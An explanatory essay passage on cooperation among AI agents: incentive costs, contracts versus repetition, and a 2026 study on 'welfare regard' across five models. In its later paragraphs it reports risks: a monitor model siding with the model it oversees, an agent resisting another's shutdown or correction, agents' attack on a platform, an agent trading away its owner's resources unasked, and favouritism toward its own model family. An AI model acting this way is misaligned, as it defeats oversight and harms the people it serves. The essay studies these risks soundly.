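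An invented example shows how this happens. Ten players each decide whether to cooperate. A cooperator loses 1 point and gives another player 2, so each cooperator adds 1 point to the total. An institution gives cooperators a bonus. The bonus itself only transfers points, but administering it uses up a quarter of a point for each point awarded. Suppose eight players will cooperate for a bonus of 2 points, but the other two will cooperate only for a bonus of 6.

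| Bonus | Cooperators | Added by cooperation | Lost to administration | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 points | 8 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 points | 10 | 10 | 15 | −5 |

Raising cooperation from 80% to 100% turns a gain in collective welfare into a loss, because getting the last two players to cooperate requires paying everyone the larger bonus. An institution that could pay each player a different bonus would do better, as long as finding out how much each one needs isn't expensive.

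The same accounting applies to contracts. In the prisoner's dilemma, the models that Tewolde and colleagues tested reached an efficiency of 0.84 with contracts and 0.77 with repetition, a difference of 0.07 points per player per round. If drawing up and enforcing a contract used up more than that, repetition would have left the models better off even though they cooperated less. Contracts had a much bigger lead in the public goods game, so they could lose more points to enforcement and still leave the models better off.

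### Regard for other agents

A system might avoid some of these drawbacks if its agents helped one another without any incentive. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026), a study from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, looked for such behaviour. It defines welfare regard as a disposition to consider how one's actions might benefit or harm beings that might have a welfare, and to do so for those beings' own sake. It is uncertain whether language models have a welfare, but if they do, a full account of collective welfare would have to include them.

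The study placed five models in seven realistic settings. In one, an agent's jobs fill a shared computing queue just before a deadline, and a newly arrived agent can't start its work unless the first gives up some places. In another, an agent manages an assistant that receives hostile comments on its code. Averaged over all settings, Claude Opus 4.8 acted consistently with welfare regard 38% of the time, and the other models did so 27% to 32% of the time. The rankings changed with the setting. Grok 4.3 was the most likely to give up its places in the queue but almost never comforted the assistant.

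Cassel and colleagues think cooperation among agents could both benefit and endanger people. Agents that treat each other well may behave more predictably, and some harm comes from agents failing to cooperate, as when a conflict escalates. But many safety methods depend on agents not cooperating. For example, a model used to monitor another is useless if it takes the other's side. An agent that sees shutdown or correction as harmful to another agent might also try to prevent it. Cassel and colleagues cite the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as a case of harmful cooperation, though they consider it unclear whether the agents' regard for one another was the reason.

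The evidence for these dangers is limited. The study did not establish a link between welfare regard and collusion, and it found no cases of models covertly sabotaging the research tasks. It also cannot show that concern for the other agent caused the helpful behaviour, which could come from a general habit of being helpful.

Even otherwise harmless generosity can hurt the person an agent works for. If an agent gives up its places in the queue so that someone else's agent can meet a deadline, it may miss its own owner's deadline. Total welfare rises if the other job is more urgent, but the owner may not have agreed to the trade.

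Agents also don't always help impartially. In a test where agents shared resources, Opus 4.8 gave resources to GPT-5.5 in 51% of cases when GPT-5.5 was labeled as Opus 4.8, but to another Opus 4.8 agent in 15% of cases when that agent was labeled as GPT-5.5. Cassel and colleagues give the example of a lender whose agent negotiates with customers' agents. If it offered better terms to agents from its own model family, customers who had chosen a different model would be worse off because the other agents cooperated.
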